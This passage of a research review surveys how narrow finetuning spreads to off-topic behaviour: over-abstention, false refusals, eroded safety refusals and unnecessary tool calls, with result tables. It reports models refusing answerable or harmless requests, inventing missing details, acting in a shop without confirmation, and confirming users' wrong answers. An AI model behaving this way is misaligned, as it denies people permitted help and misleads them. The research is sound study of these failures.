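| Correct, original model | 66.8 | 80.6 | 66.8 | 40.3 |
| Correct, ordinary tuning | 69.5 | 80.3 | 55.0 | 21.0 |
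| Correct, "I don't know" tuning | 63.9 | 79.4 | 45.4 | 17.2 |
| Declined, ordinary tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 30.5 |
| Declined, "I don't know" tuning | 14.5 | 4.4 | 41.4 | 57.2 |

On TriviaQA, correct answers fell by 21 points after "I don't know" tuning. Ordinary tuning, the control, led to a 12-point drop without any abstentions in its targets. On Natural Questions, ordinary tuning accounted for 19 of the 23 points lost. The abstention examples therefore account for only part of the drop on each dataset.

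The 30.5% in the table is strange because the ordinary training data had not been changed to encourage the model to decline. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning can undermine a model's ability to decline. Some of the 30.5% may be unusable output that counted as neither right nor wrong. Either way, the 57.2% for Natural Questions probably overstates how much abstention the "I don't know" examples caused.

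Although 80% of its training targets were "I don't know", the multiple-choice model declined only 14.5% of new MMLU questions, so a model doesn't simply abstain at the rate in its training data. It declined a smaller share of ARC-Challenge questions, which the original model had answered correctly more often. This suggests that the model had learnt something about the limits of its knowledge. We can't tell why the model trained on open questions did so much worse, because the two models differed in training method as well as question format. The open-question model had all its weights updated, while the multiple-choice model used LoRA.

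Zhu and colleagues propose two causes of over-abstention, both in the training labels. In the first, static conflict, two questions can have nearly identical internal representations in the model, yet one is labelled with its answer and the other with "I don't know" because the model happened to get it wrong. Training then pushes the model toward opposite responses to similar inputs. In the second, dynamic conflict, the model improves during training, but questions it can now answer are still labelled "I don't know". To test for this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained the model on questions it could already answer reliably. Its score rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where its chance of being right had been below one half.

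On TriviaQA, the paper's counts put the equivalent figure between 12% and 23%, depending on how many questions were used for the brief training. Over-abstention was worse on TriviaQA than on MMLU, so outdated labels probably don't explain most of it. The paper's remedy, dropping the conflicting examples, raises its combined score but doesn't always reduce abstention. On MMLU, it cut wrong answers from 21.6% to 9.6% and correct ones from 63.9% to 53.3%, while the share of questions the model declined rose from 14.5% to 37%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

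### Newer models and the price of a wrong answer

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether models abstain properly when they can draw on both retrieved passages and their own knowledge. It includes three models tuned for abstention. Two of them, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, correctly abstained on 89.3% and 89.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% and 57.0% before tuning. But they attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable ones, while the models in the main comparison attempted at least 78.7%. The third, Abstain-R1, attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions and correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable ones. Its balanced training set may have helped, but its training differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the balance.

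The 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined weren't especially difficult. Other models answered 65.7% of them correctly on average, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions. The model it was tuned from had answered 43.2% of the 395 correctly, so tuning replaced about 170 correct answers with abstentions. *DeclineCraft* concludes that tuning moves a model along the trade-off curve without raising the curve. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such tuning, matched the Abstain-R1 model's rate of correct abstention and attempted more of the answerable questions.

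Some unwanted abstention is a direct result of the training objective. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a score determines which behaviour training strengthens, with a penalty $\lambda$ for being wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, then a model that is right with probability $p$ does better by answering only when

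$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50% with $\lambda = 1$, or above 91% with $\lambda = 10$. The results fit this fairly well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model trained without the penalty solved 88.5% of all problems but only 33.6% of those that the $\lambda = 1$ model declined. The $\lambda = 10$ model declined about a third of the set, and the unpenalised model could solve 75.2% of those problems. Because 75.2% is below 91%, the $\lambda = 10$ model was right to decline them under this scoring, though by the usual count this is a great deal of over-abstention. An office that considers one invented legal citation worse than ten unanswered questions should expect a similar result and may want it.

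All of these experiments test a general tendency to abstain. Their known questions mostly come from the same kind of source as the training data, so they are near queries at best. The rates therefore don't measure how often a model would abstain on an unrelated request, such as one for a soup recipe.

### Domains left out of training

Zhang and colleagues divided their questions by domain. Their ParaRel dataset has 31 domains, each containing one kind of fact, such as a person's citizenship. They trained on the first 15 and tested on those and the other 16. They split MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, roughly in half. The untrained domains are off-topic but close to the training data, since they use the same question format and ask for the same sort of short answer.

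Their results include the share of questions that each tuned model answered, and the original model's accuracy on both that share and the full set. From these we can work out how many of the original model's correct answers became abstentions. For instance, the tuned 13-billion-parameter model answered 44.0% of questions in the trained ParaRel domains. The original model had been right on 78.5% of those, or 34.5% of the full set. Its accuracy on the full set was 41.5%, so the tuned model abstained on the other 7 points, which is 17% of the questions the original had answered correctly.

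| Share of known questions declined | Trained domains | Untrained domains |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3 billion parameters | 12% | 37% |
| ParaRel, 7 billion | 16% | 49% |
| ParaRel, 13 billion | 17% | 40% |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 85% | 82% |
| MMLU, 13 billion | 43% | 37% |

On ParaRel, the models were two to three times as likely to decline a known question if its domain was missing from the training data. There was no such difference on MMLU, but the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU figures mean little because the original model was right only about 27% to 31% of the time on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. The ParaRel difference may be partly due to the models sensibly declining questions that the original had answered correctly by luck. The original was less accurate in the untrained domains, so more of its correct answers there may have been lucky guesses.

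Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of spread a success. They describe abstention as a "meta-skill" that isn't tied to a task, and report that their models declined 87% to 99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, about things like imaginary animals, compared with 2% to 28% for the original models. Because these sets had no answerable questions, they couldn't show whether the models also declined questions they should have answered.

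*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, cites earlier research by Feng and co-authors in which abstention learnt through instruction tuning carried over poorly to other domains. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, because a model can abstain readily in a new domain and still do so on the wrong questions, which is roughly what the ParaRel figures show.

Yang and colleagues tested their TriviaQA models on several other datasets, including two close to the training topic. On the first, a set of general-knowledge questions called Non-AmbigQA, three of the four versions declined about the same share of known questions as they had on TriviaQA (between 9.8% and 13.6%). The fourth, Multisample, declined 24.4%, up from 15.9% on TriviaQA. The second was a set of 1,000 questions that the model had generated and could very likely answer. The tuned models declined 3.6% to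 9.4% of these.

Their far set consisted of requests for summaries, creative writing and general conversation, and they used GPT-4 to rate the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 8.62, Multisample 8.56 and a version trained to state its confidence 8.61. The ratings don't separate abstentions from other weaknesses, but they put a rough limit on how often the models abstained. If an abstention scored 1 and nothing else changed, Multisample's drop of 0.06 would correspond to abstaining on about 0.8% of requests. For this method, abstention seems to have spread fairly widely among factual questions but very little to other tasks. One possible reason is that tasks such as writing a poem don't usually raise the question of whether the model knows the answer.

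Some of the answers that counted as abstentions were also correct. On the 1,000 easy questions, Multisample expressed ignorance in 9.4% of its answers and gave the right information in 96.2%, so at least 5.6% did both. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which used questions about images, further training raised the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions almost to the maximum, but some responses declined and then attempted an answer. A high abstention rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learnt to abstain without also attempting an answer.

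In one experiment, the trained behaviour spread too little. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When every test prompt omitted the instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, because the model had learned to abstain only when given the instruction. This shows that training can limit a behaviour to certain prompts, but the model could identify these prompts by a piece of text. A topic is much harder to identify this way, since a legal question can use almost any words.

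### Abstaining on one subject

None of these studies trained a model to abstain on one subject and answer normally on everything else, and then counted its abstentions on the other subjects. The closest is *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, which tested abstention on chosen concepts and behaviour elsewhere, but its concepts were narrower than a field such as law.

Unlearning research has a similar structure. It aims to remove certain material, called the forget set, from a model without damaging what the model knows about a retain set. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, applied it to masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order rather than from left to right. For each forget-set question, they trained the model towards the predictions it would make if the question and answer were both hidden. When the benchmark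 supplied retain-set questions, each training step also included an equal number of these with their normal answers.

The resulting model usually gave an empty answer to forget-set questions, such as one about the birthplace of an invented author. Garber and Tirer prefer this to a fluent reply because an empty answer can't reveal part of the fact or replace it with a false one. They report that their method preserved performance on the retained material better than earlier methods. That material includes similar questions about other invented authors, so the test is reasonably demanding. But a drop in performance could come from empty answers or from ordinary forgetting, so it measures leakage only indirectly. An office would also want its model to say something to the user, and training a model to produce a sentence might spread differently from training it to produce nothing.

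### AbstentionBench

The studies above tuned models specifically to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues instead tested 20 existing models to see how well they abstain and how general-purpose training affects this. To build AbstentionBench, they reviewed 82 datasets and kept those in which at least some questions called for abstention. The benchmark has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to catch models that abstain too often.

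The questions cover six scenarios. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise (one dataset includes a question about why mice can catch cats), and some depend on events after the model's training ended. Others call for a personal opinion, leave out necessary facts, or don't make clear what the user wants.

No model was best on every dataset. Scores ranged from almost perfect on questions about unknowable things to almost zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made hardly any difference. The models' precision was generally high, meaning that when they abstained, they were usually right to. This is a useful baseline because it suggests that frequent abstention on answerable questions would be a change from how untuned models behave. But the models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date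 from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

The most relevant result comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared two models trained to reason step by step, mainly on mathematics, coding and science, with the versions they were made from. Each pair shared the same architecture and original training data. Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average, even though it made the models more accurate on solvable problems. The drop appeared on all of the benchmark's datasets, including ones far from mathematics. Allowing one model more tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a confident final answer, sometimes after making up the missing information.

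Training rewarded a definite answer on one group of subjects, and the models became more likely to give one on others. This is the opposite direction of spread from the office's problem. It still tests a general tendency, because nobody tried to limit the habit to mathematics, but the off-topic questions range from closely related to mathematics to very far from it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked abstention across the training stages of Tülu 3, an open project that published its models from each stage. Supervised finetuning and training on human preferences mostly improved abstention, but abstention on questions with missing facts fell sharply during supervised finetuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check, made abstention worse.

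They warn that the Tülu gains may be inflated. One of the 20 datasets comes from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't comply with, and Tülu's training data included CoCoNot's training portion. The OLMo models have the same problem. The test questions were separate from the training questions but very similar to them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with CoCoNot's style of question, which wouldn't help on questions from other sources.

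A system prompt describing when to abstain improved results for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. An office could try this before training a model.

### Refusing harmless requests

Companies train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and these models sometimes refuse harmless ones too. Researchers call this over-refusal or false refusal. Tests for it usually contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. The office calls these near queries, and the trained topic here is harm in general. A model that does badly on such a test might still answer every harmless request that doesn't resemble a harmful one, such as a request for a recipe.

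Chat models also start from very different refusal rates, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the structure of safety-training answers affects false refusals. Of the several official chat versions it tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The companies don't disclose how they trained these versions, so it is hard to separate the effect of new refusal examples from that of the old ones. The study therefore ran its main experiments on base models, which haven't yet had that training. This gives a cleaner comparison, but an office will almost always start from a chat model, and the same refusal examples may affect it differently.

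The order of training can matter when one model has to learn both abstention and refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models in separate stages to decline questions they couldn't answer (the knowledge stage) and requests they shouldn't fulfil (the safety stage). When the safety stage came first, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate, but their general ability and number of correct answers dropped substantially. When the knowledge stage came first, they learnt both behaviours and kept their abilities. The paper suggests that safety training can suppress answers of all kinds if knowledge training follows it.

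An office that wants one model to abstain on law and refuse on finance would also have to choose which habit to train first. The experiment used general categories, so the order that worked better there may not be better for these two topics. A drop in correct answers also suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because the model may be giving wrong answers instead of refusing. It would be sensible to train a model in each order and measure separately how often it abstains and refuses off-topic.

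None of these experiments trained a model to refuse questions about an ordinary subject such as finance and then counted its refusals on unrelated subjects. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* came close with its two copying tasks, but those tasks are more clearly separated than finance is from other subjects.

### Harmless training that weakens refusal

Finetuning can also remove refusals that the office wants to keep. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. They then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. The models strongly refused 42.6% of these requests on average before finetuning and fewer than 10% afterwards. Many of the other answers after finetuning complied with the harmful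 request.

By the leakage formula, refusal fell by more than 32 percentage points on far off-topic queries. The training data were ordinary customer service messages, so the drop didn't require harmful examples. It was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal details. Swapping the customer and support agent roles in the training data somewhat reduced disclosure of those details but didn't reliably restore refusals.

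Choudhari and Singh also asked the models philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. The answers often drifted back to the training domain, and models trained on personal details sometimes revealed them. This is closer to the office's problem than the loss of refusals is, because something specific to the training domain appeared in answers to questions outside it. However, the experiment showed subject matter spreading, and they didn't try to confine a particular response, such as a refusal or a tool call, to questions about bookings.

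The models were small, and larger ones may lose fewer of their refusals. But the office also wants a small model for its medical questions, and the training set would contain only helpful tool calls. Counting only unwanted tool calls and new refusals wouldn't show whether the finetuned model had stopped refusing a request for help with poisoning someone. The far off-topic set should therefore include some requests that the original model refuses, and the evaluator should report how many of those the finetuned model now answers.

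## Tool calling: what has been recorded

Research on tool calling is closer to the office's situation than research on abstention and refusal is. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to search one specialist library, then offered it tools for other subjects and counted how often it called one that didn't fit.

### From question to answer

In tool calling, the prompt contains a schema, a machine-readable description of each tool and its arguments. The model writes a call and stops. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then writes its answer.

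*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a training example that contains all four. The tool searches a library of theorems for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The example gives the schema and then a theorem to prove, about a fraction that can't be simplified. In its first turn, the model reasons about the problem and searches for a useful theorem. The search returns a list, and the model writes the finished proof in its last turn. The loss normally skips the search results, so the model learns to use them without learning to predict them.

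The office's medical examples end at the tool call, so they don't show how to use the result. Suppose the office trains a model on a few hundred of them, and someone asks how long an adult should take amoxicillin for a sinus infection. The model will very probably begin with a search, because every training target began with a call. If the search returns a passage recommending five to seven days, the model has to rely on what it could do before finetuning to turn that passage into an answer. It may also search again, because every turn it was trained on was a call.

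Suppose someone then asks the same model for a lentil soup recipe, with the same schema and chat markers. The original model would almost certainly have begun with prose, but finetuning raised the probability of opening with a call, and no training example showed a prompt where a call was wrong. If the model does open with a call, nothing later is likely to stop it, since the tool's only argument accepts any text and "lentil soup recipe" is a valid query. A search tool like the one Chung and colleagues used returns its closest matches, however distant. The model would get several passages on fibre and sodium, with nothing to indicate that the search was pointless.

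### Training on one search tool

Chung and colleagues started from Goedel-Prover-V2, a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers had trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. It had almost stopped calling tools. They tested it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark whose tools cover subjects such as weather and databases. The model scored 4.6% on the prompts written by the benchmark's creators, compared with 89.4% for Qwen3-32B. Training it on 100 examples of Lean searches raised the score to 83.8%, though none of the examples involved BFCL's tools.

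The habit of calling tools returned along with the ability to call them. BFCL has an irrelevance category, where none of the listed tools fits the request and the model should not call any.

| Model | Irrelevance prompts answered with a call |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4% |
| After 100 Lean search examples | 78% |
| After 1,000 | 64% |
| After 18,000 | 51% |

By the usual formula, leakage after 100 examples is 74 percentage points, but this overstates the effect because the starting model hardly called any tools. Compared with Qwen3-32B, which used tools normally, the increase is 58 points. Chung and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to training data in which every example contained a call. Larger training sets caused less leakage, but the model went through the set of 100 examples 128 times and the set of 18,000 only once, so we can't tell whether the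 difference came from more variety or less repetition.

The test also differs from the office's case because in BFCL the model gets new tools that don't fit the question, while the office's model would still have its clinical search tool when staff ask about soup. Nobody in this research trained a model to call a tool on one topic and then counted its calls to that tool on unrelated questions.

The effect of training varied widely among smaller models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained adapters on office tasks, such as managing calendars and email, together with the public examples that all contain calls. On the 240 irrelevance prompts, Qwen3-4B made a call on 27 (11%) before training and 60 (25%) afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 19% to 65%, while Falcon3-3B stayed at about 65%. Around 7% of the training examples opened without a call, but none of these showed a tool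 that looked suitable but wasn't.

The sampled errors fit that explanation. When asked for an external rate of return, the 4-billion-parameter model called a tool that calculates internal rate of return. But it never called a tool for requests that mentioned meetings or emails and needed no action, such as a request to draft a reminder to paste into a chat. This suggests that unneeded calls to the clinical search tool are more likely on a question about vitamins than on one about soup, although the Goedel-Prover results show that heavier training can spread the habit much further.

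### Calls when no tool fits

Models also call tools unnecessarily without any narrow finetuning, so the baseline rate is rarely zero. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) argues that the tools in BFCL's irrelevance category are often so unrelated to the question that the mismatch is easy to spot. Its benchmark uses closer mismatches, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool looks up student records. The model has to choose whether to call a tool, ask a follow-up question, answer directly or say it can't help. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always a guess.

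In 258 of the 3,652 questions, the prompt lists no tools. Ross and colleagues counted a model as choosing whichever of four prepared answers it assigned the highest probability. On these questions, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call 67% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 57% and Qwen 2.5 7B 21%. For GPT-4o, they had a model judge classify its written answers and found a tool-call rate of 26%, but that test had only 18 questions without a tool. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

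The form of a request, as well as its subject, can affect whether a model calls a tool. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) found that models called irrelevant tools more often when the tool's structure matched the request more closely. The paper doesn't establish whether this tendency comes from pretraining or from finetuning on tool use. A search tool with one free-text argument can accept almost any request, so models may be especially likely to call it unnecessarily.

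### Calls for answers the model already has

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, measured how often models use a tool for questions they can answer alone. If a model can answer a share $\alpha$ of all questions without tools, and uses a tool on a share $\beta$ of those, then

$$\text{tool overuse rate} = \alpha\beta$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate was 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.3% for Mistral 7B. Mistral's rate is lower partly because it can solve fewer problems without tools (50.6%, compared with 82.3% for Llama). Dividing each model's rate by the share it solved without tools gives a $\beta$ of about 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral. $\beta$ is more useful than the rate for an office comparing models.

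Whether a tool call is necessary depends on the model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defined necessity separately for each of four models, based on what each could do without tools. The models' tool use didn't match this definition on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. These figures can include missing calls as well as unnecessary ones, so they aren't rates of over-calling.

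### Calls made before asking the user

Sometimes a model has the right tool but should ask for missing information before calling it. Ross and colleagues removed a required detail from some of their questions. The Qwen and xLAM models asked for the detail more than half the time, but they often made it up and called the tool instead.

In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, some tasks involved two contacts with the same first name. No version of Qwen3-4B asked which one the user meant, and one finetuned version invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. The training examples taught the model to get confirmation before deleting an event or sending an email, but this habit didn't carry over reliably to an online shop's unfamiliar tools. There, the model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times in 547 tasks, up from 7 before training, even though it completed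 83% of the tasks instead of 74%.

### How over-calling differs from refusal

Calls are easier to detect than refusals, but scores still depend on how strict the parser is. In its irrelevance test, BFCL counts any answer without a readable call as a correct decision not to call. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 100% because BFCL's parser couldn't read any of its calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* measured 87.5% with a more lenient parser.

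An unnecessary tool call often wastes only time and money. Given tools, Llama 3.1 8B made an average of 2.5 calls per GSM8K problem, and its accuracy rose by less than one point. But calls can also make answers worse. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on harder mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 54.5% when it had tools. Qian and colleagues describe models that repeat the same search or ignore an error message from the tool. On questions about changing facts, however, tools raised Llama's accuracy from 26% to 56%, so judging whether a call is harmful or useful requires looking at the question.

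Listing tools in the prompt can change a model's answer even when the model calls none of them. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions that models could answer from memory, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered them first with no tool listed, then with a related but useless tool listed, such as a lookup for current weather.

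| Model | Correct, no tool listed | Correct, tool listed | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Overall, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Flash-Lite rarely called the tool but often declined to answer. For example, it identified an anemometer when no tool was listed, but when the weather lookup was available, it said it could only provide weather information. Grok made unnecessary calls on 16% of questions and still got every one right. Each model answered each question only once per condition, and the judge was a Gemini model, but neither problem is likely to explain a 76-point drop.

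An office that counted only calls would therefore consider Flash-Lite nearly perfect. It needs to check whether the model answered the question as well.

### Listing and removing the tool

Because the tool list affects behaviour, an evaluator should vary it separately from the topic. For the office's medical model, the correct responses would be:

| Tools listed | Medical question | Soup recipe |
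|---|---|---|
| Clinical search | Call it | Answer without a call |
| None | Answer, or say that no search is available | Answer |
| Currency converter | Answer, or say that no search is available | Answer without a call |
| Clinical search and recipe search | Call the clinical search | Answer, or call the recipe search |

The original and finetuned models should both be tested on all eight combinations. If the finetuned model calls the clinical search when asked about soup but ignores the currency converter, its habit is probably tied to the search tool. If it calls the converter too, it has learnt to call whatever is available. If a model makes a call when no tool is listed, the call is made up, and the office's software couldn't run it.

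The runs without a tool also show which questions the model can answer alone. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses such runs to confirm the difficulty of its tasks, which range from easy ones that mostly need no tool to hard ones that models can almost never solve without one. Including both easy and hard tasks prevents a model from scoring well by always or never calling a tool.

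Tests also need to control for earlier messages. In Paturi and colleagues' experiment, models lost 1,056 correct answers when the tool was present. Placing a successful tool call earlier in the conversation restored 410 of these, but models lost 232 other correct answers that they had still given with the tool present. Llama's score rose from 38.0% to 65.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell slightly. An office whose staff ask several questions in one conversation should test soup questions after medical ones as well as in a new chat.

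### Training on examples without a call

*Hammer* (2024) found that finetuning small models on a public set of 60,000 tool-calling examples made them better at choosing functions but worse at recognising when none fitted. The obvious remedy is to include examples where the model shouldn't call a tool. The paper made these by removing the correct function from the list in 7,500 examples and setting the target to an empty list of calls.

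Ross and colleagues measured the drawbacks of such training. They started with 4- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary tool-use data, then compared supervised finetuning and preference training as ways of adding When2Call examples. Preference training shows the model a right and a wrong response to the same prompt and makes the right one more probable relative to the wrong one.

| | Correctly made no call | Correct call when needed |
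|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool data | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4B, with supervised examples | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| 4B, with preference training | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| 8B, ordinary tool data | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8B, with supervised examples | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, with preference training | 78.1% | 62.5% |

Training on supervised examples substantially reduced unnecessary calls but lowered accuracy by about 5 or 6 points when a call was needed. Preference training did better on both measures, and the 8B model lost no accuracy when a call was needed. Preference training also used different data, including pairs that contrasted a correct call with a faulty one, so the training method may not explain all of the improvement.

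Ross and colleagues also trained models on tool descriptions paired with randomly chosen, unrelated questions. This improved the 4B model's When2Call score but again made it call tools too rarely.

The kind of no-call example affects how often a model makes unnecessary calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* first added tasks in which the necessary tool was missing, but Qwen3-4B still made unnecessary calls on 60 of the 240 irrelevance prompts. The researchers then tried 1,500 near misses, in which the available tools fit the subject but couldn't do the job. Unnecessary calls dropped from 60 to 25, slightly below the original model's 27. Across five categories where a call was needed, the model failed to make one on 20 of 2,111 prompts, compared with 31 without the near misses.

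The near misses did not increase missed calls there, but in the shop they raised the number of purchases, cancellations and refunds made without confirmation from 24 to 64. The paper's explanation is that the examples made the model better at choosing between calling and declining, but less likely to take the step in between, asking the user. This comes from a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

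Training on mixed examples can also teach a model to rely on its own knowledge. Qian and colleagues trained models on problems that combined steps needing a tool with steps that didn't, with a written reason for each choice. On GSM8K, which wasn't in the training data, tool overuse fell from 66.2% to 37.8% for Llama and from 30.3% to 15.8% for Mistral, and accuracy rose slightly for both. On the harder mathematics set that supplied some of the training problems, Llama's overuse rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%.

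*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a larger reduction in tool use, 82.8%, from preference training based on what the model knew. Accuracy improved as well. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning encourages overuse if the reward depends only on a correct final answer, since unnecessary calls don't lower the reward. More balanced rewards cut unnecessary calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, without reducing accuracy.

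An office could first try adding an instruction to the system prompt. Paturi and colleagues added a short passage saying that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer. With the useless tool listed, Llama's correct answers rose from 38.0% to 83.6% and Flash-Lite's from 23.4% to 64.4%. But GPT-OSS 20B, which hadn't had the problem, began to skip calls it needed, and its call rate on questions meant for the tool fell from 94.4% to 72.4%.

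Training against unnecessary calls can overshoot much further. When *Small agents should know what their tools do* added the missing-tool examples to Falcon3-3B's training, the model's calls in the unfamiliar shop fell from 6.2 per task to 0.01. An early version of Qwen3-4B was trained on public data that included stock phrases about lacking access to a tool. It made no call on 374 of 400 simple prompts that needed one, and in 255 of those it wrote that it did not have the tool, although the prompt listed it. The same model succeeded on more than 99% of new tasks of the kinds it had trained on.

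## The view that the data leave the boundary unstated

Near-miss examples cut unnecessary tool calls because they showed the model where the habit should stop, which its earlier training data had not done. One view of leakage generalises from this and holds that a narrow training set shows what to do on the topic but not elsewhere, so a model that applies the habit everywhere fits the data as well as one that applies it only where the office wants.

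### Two rules with the same loss

Suppose the office trains its financial model on 500 financial questions, each with a refusal as the target. The first two queries below are in the training set and the last two are not.

| Query | Target | "Refuse finance" | "Refuse everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I move my savings into index funds? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Is it worth paying off my mortgage early? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
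| Why did so many banks fail after 1929? | None | Answer | Refuse |
| How do I make lentil soup? | None | Answer | Refuse |

The two rules disagree only in the last two rows, where there is no target to check them against. The finetuning loss is a sum over training examples, so the weights affect it only through the probabilities they give to the targets. If one set of weights follows the narrow rule, another follows the broad rule, and both give the same probabilities to the 500 refusals, then

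$$p_{\text{narrow}}(y_i \mid x_i) = p_{\text{broad}}(y_i \mid x_i) \ \text{ for all } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_{\text{narrow}} = L_{\text{broad}}$$

whatever either model does with soup. Collecting 5,000 financial questions instead of 500 would only add more rows like the first two.

Many other rules also fit the training data, such as "refuse anything that mentions money", "refuse requests for advice" and "refuse these 500 questions and no others". In the bird-name experiment by Betley and colleagues, the training data fitted both "use nineteenth-century names for birds" and "behave as if it were the nineteenth century", and the model's answers on other subjects matched the second rule.

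Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, built a dataset with a gap of this kind. They trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, on greatest common divisor problems. In some examples the user asked for the solution, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user proposes" fitted the data equally well. After training, the model confirmed more wrong answers, even to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. This happened with greatest common divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice, although the effect was larger in other mathematics than in capital cities or medical advice.

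They also ran a toy experiment that resembles the office's problem more closely. They taught a version of Gemma to name a colour when given a point on a plane and a word from one of seven categories, including animals, foods, positive emotions and random strings. Once the model had learnt the task perfectly, they changed the correct colours for positive emotions only and finetuned it on nine of those words. The model learnt the new colours, but its accuracy in all the other categories dropped to zero. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it applied the new colours everywhere or forgot the old ones.

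### Contrast examples

If the training set doesn't show where refusals should stop, an obvious remedy is to add examples that do. The office could add a request for a lentil soup recipe, with the recipe as the target. Refusing only finance would then fit the data better than refusing everything, because a model that refuses everything might give the recipe's first word a probability of 0.001, which would add 6.9 to the loss, while a model that refuses only finance would add very little.

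But a contrast example is evidence only against rules that get it wrong. The rule "refuse everything except soup" fits the enlarged dataset perfectly. Something similar happened in the colour experiment when Azarbal and colleagues added one word from another category, with its original colours, to the finetuning data. The model got that word right but usually still failed on other words from the same category. When they added five words from one category, accuracy rose in that category and sometimes in others. Accuracy recovered most slowly on negative emotions, the category closest in meaning to the one they had changed. For random strings, however, adding just one restored much of the accuracy on the others.

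The greatest-common-divisor model showed the same dependence on distance. Of the kinds of contrast data tested, only corrections of wrong answers about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming such answers, while corrections about more distant subjects did not. For the office, this suggests that a few hundred recipes might protect other queries far from the boundary but do little for a history essay on the crash of 1929. The office would need contrast examples from near the boundary, and would have to decide where the boundary runs before writing them.

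Nobody can write contrast examples for every subject. Clarke (2025), in *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision*, argues that a satisfactory solution shouldn't need comprehensive data, because such data may be impossible to obtain. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* also treats extra data as the standard remedy but considers it sometimes impractical, for instance when a developer can't detect the unwanted behaviour by testing. Its alternative is to find the internal directions that represent an unwanted concept and remove them from the model's activations during finetuning. An unwanted refusal is fairly easy to spot, so the office's main difficulty is writing examples for enough subjects.

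### The KL penalty
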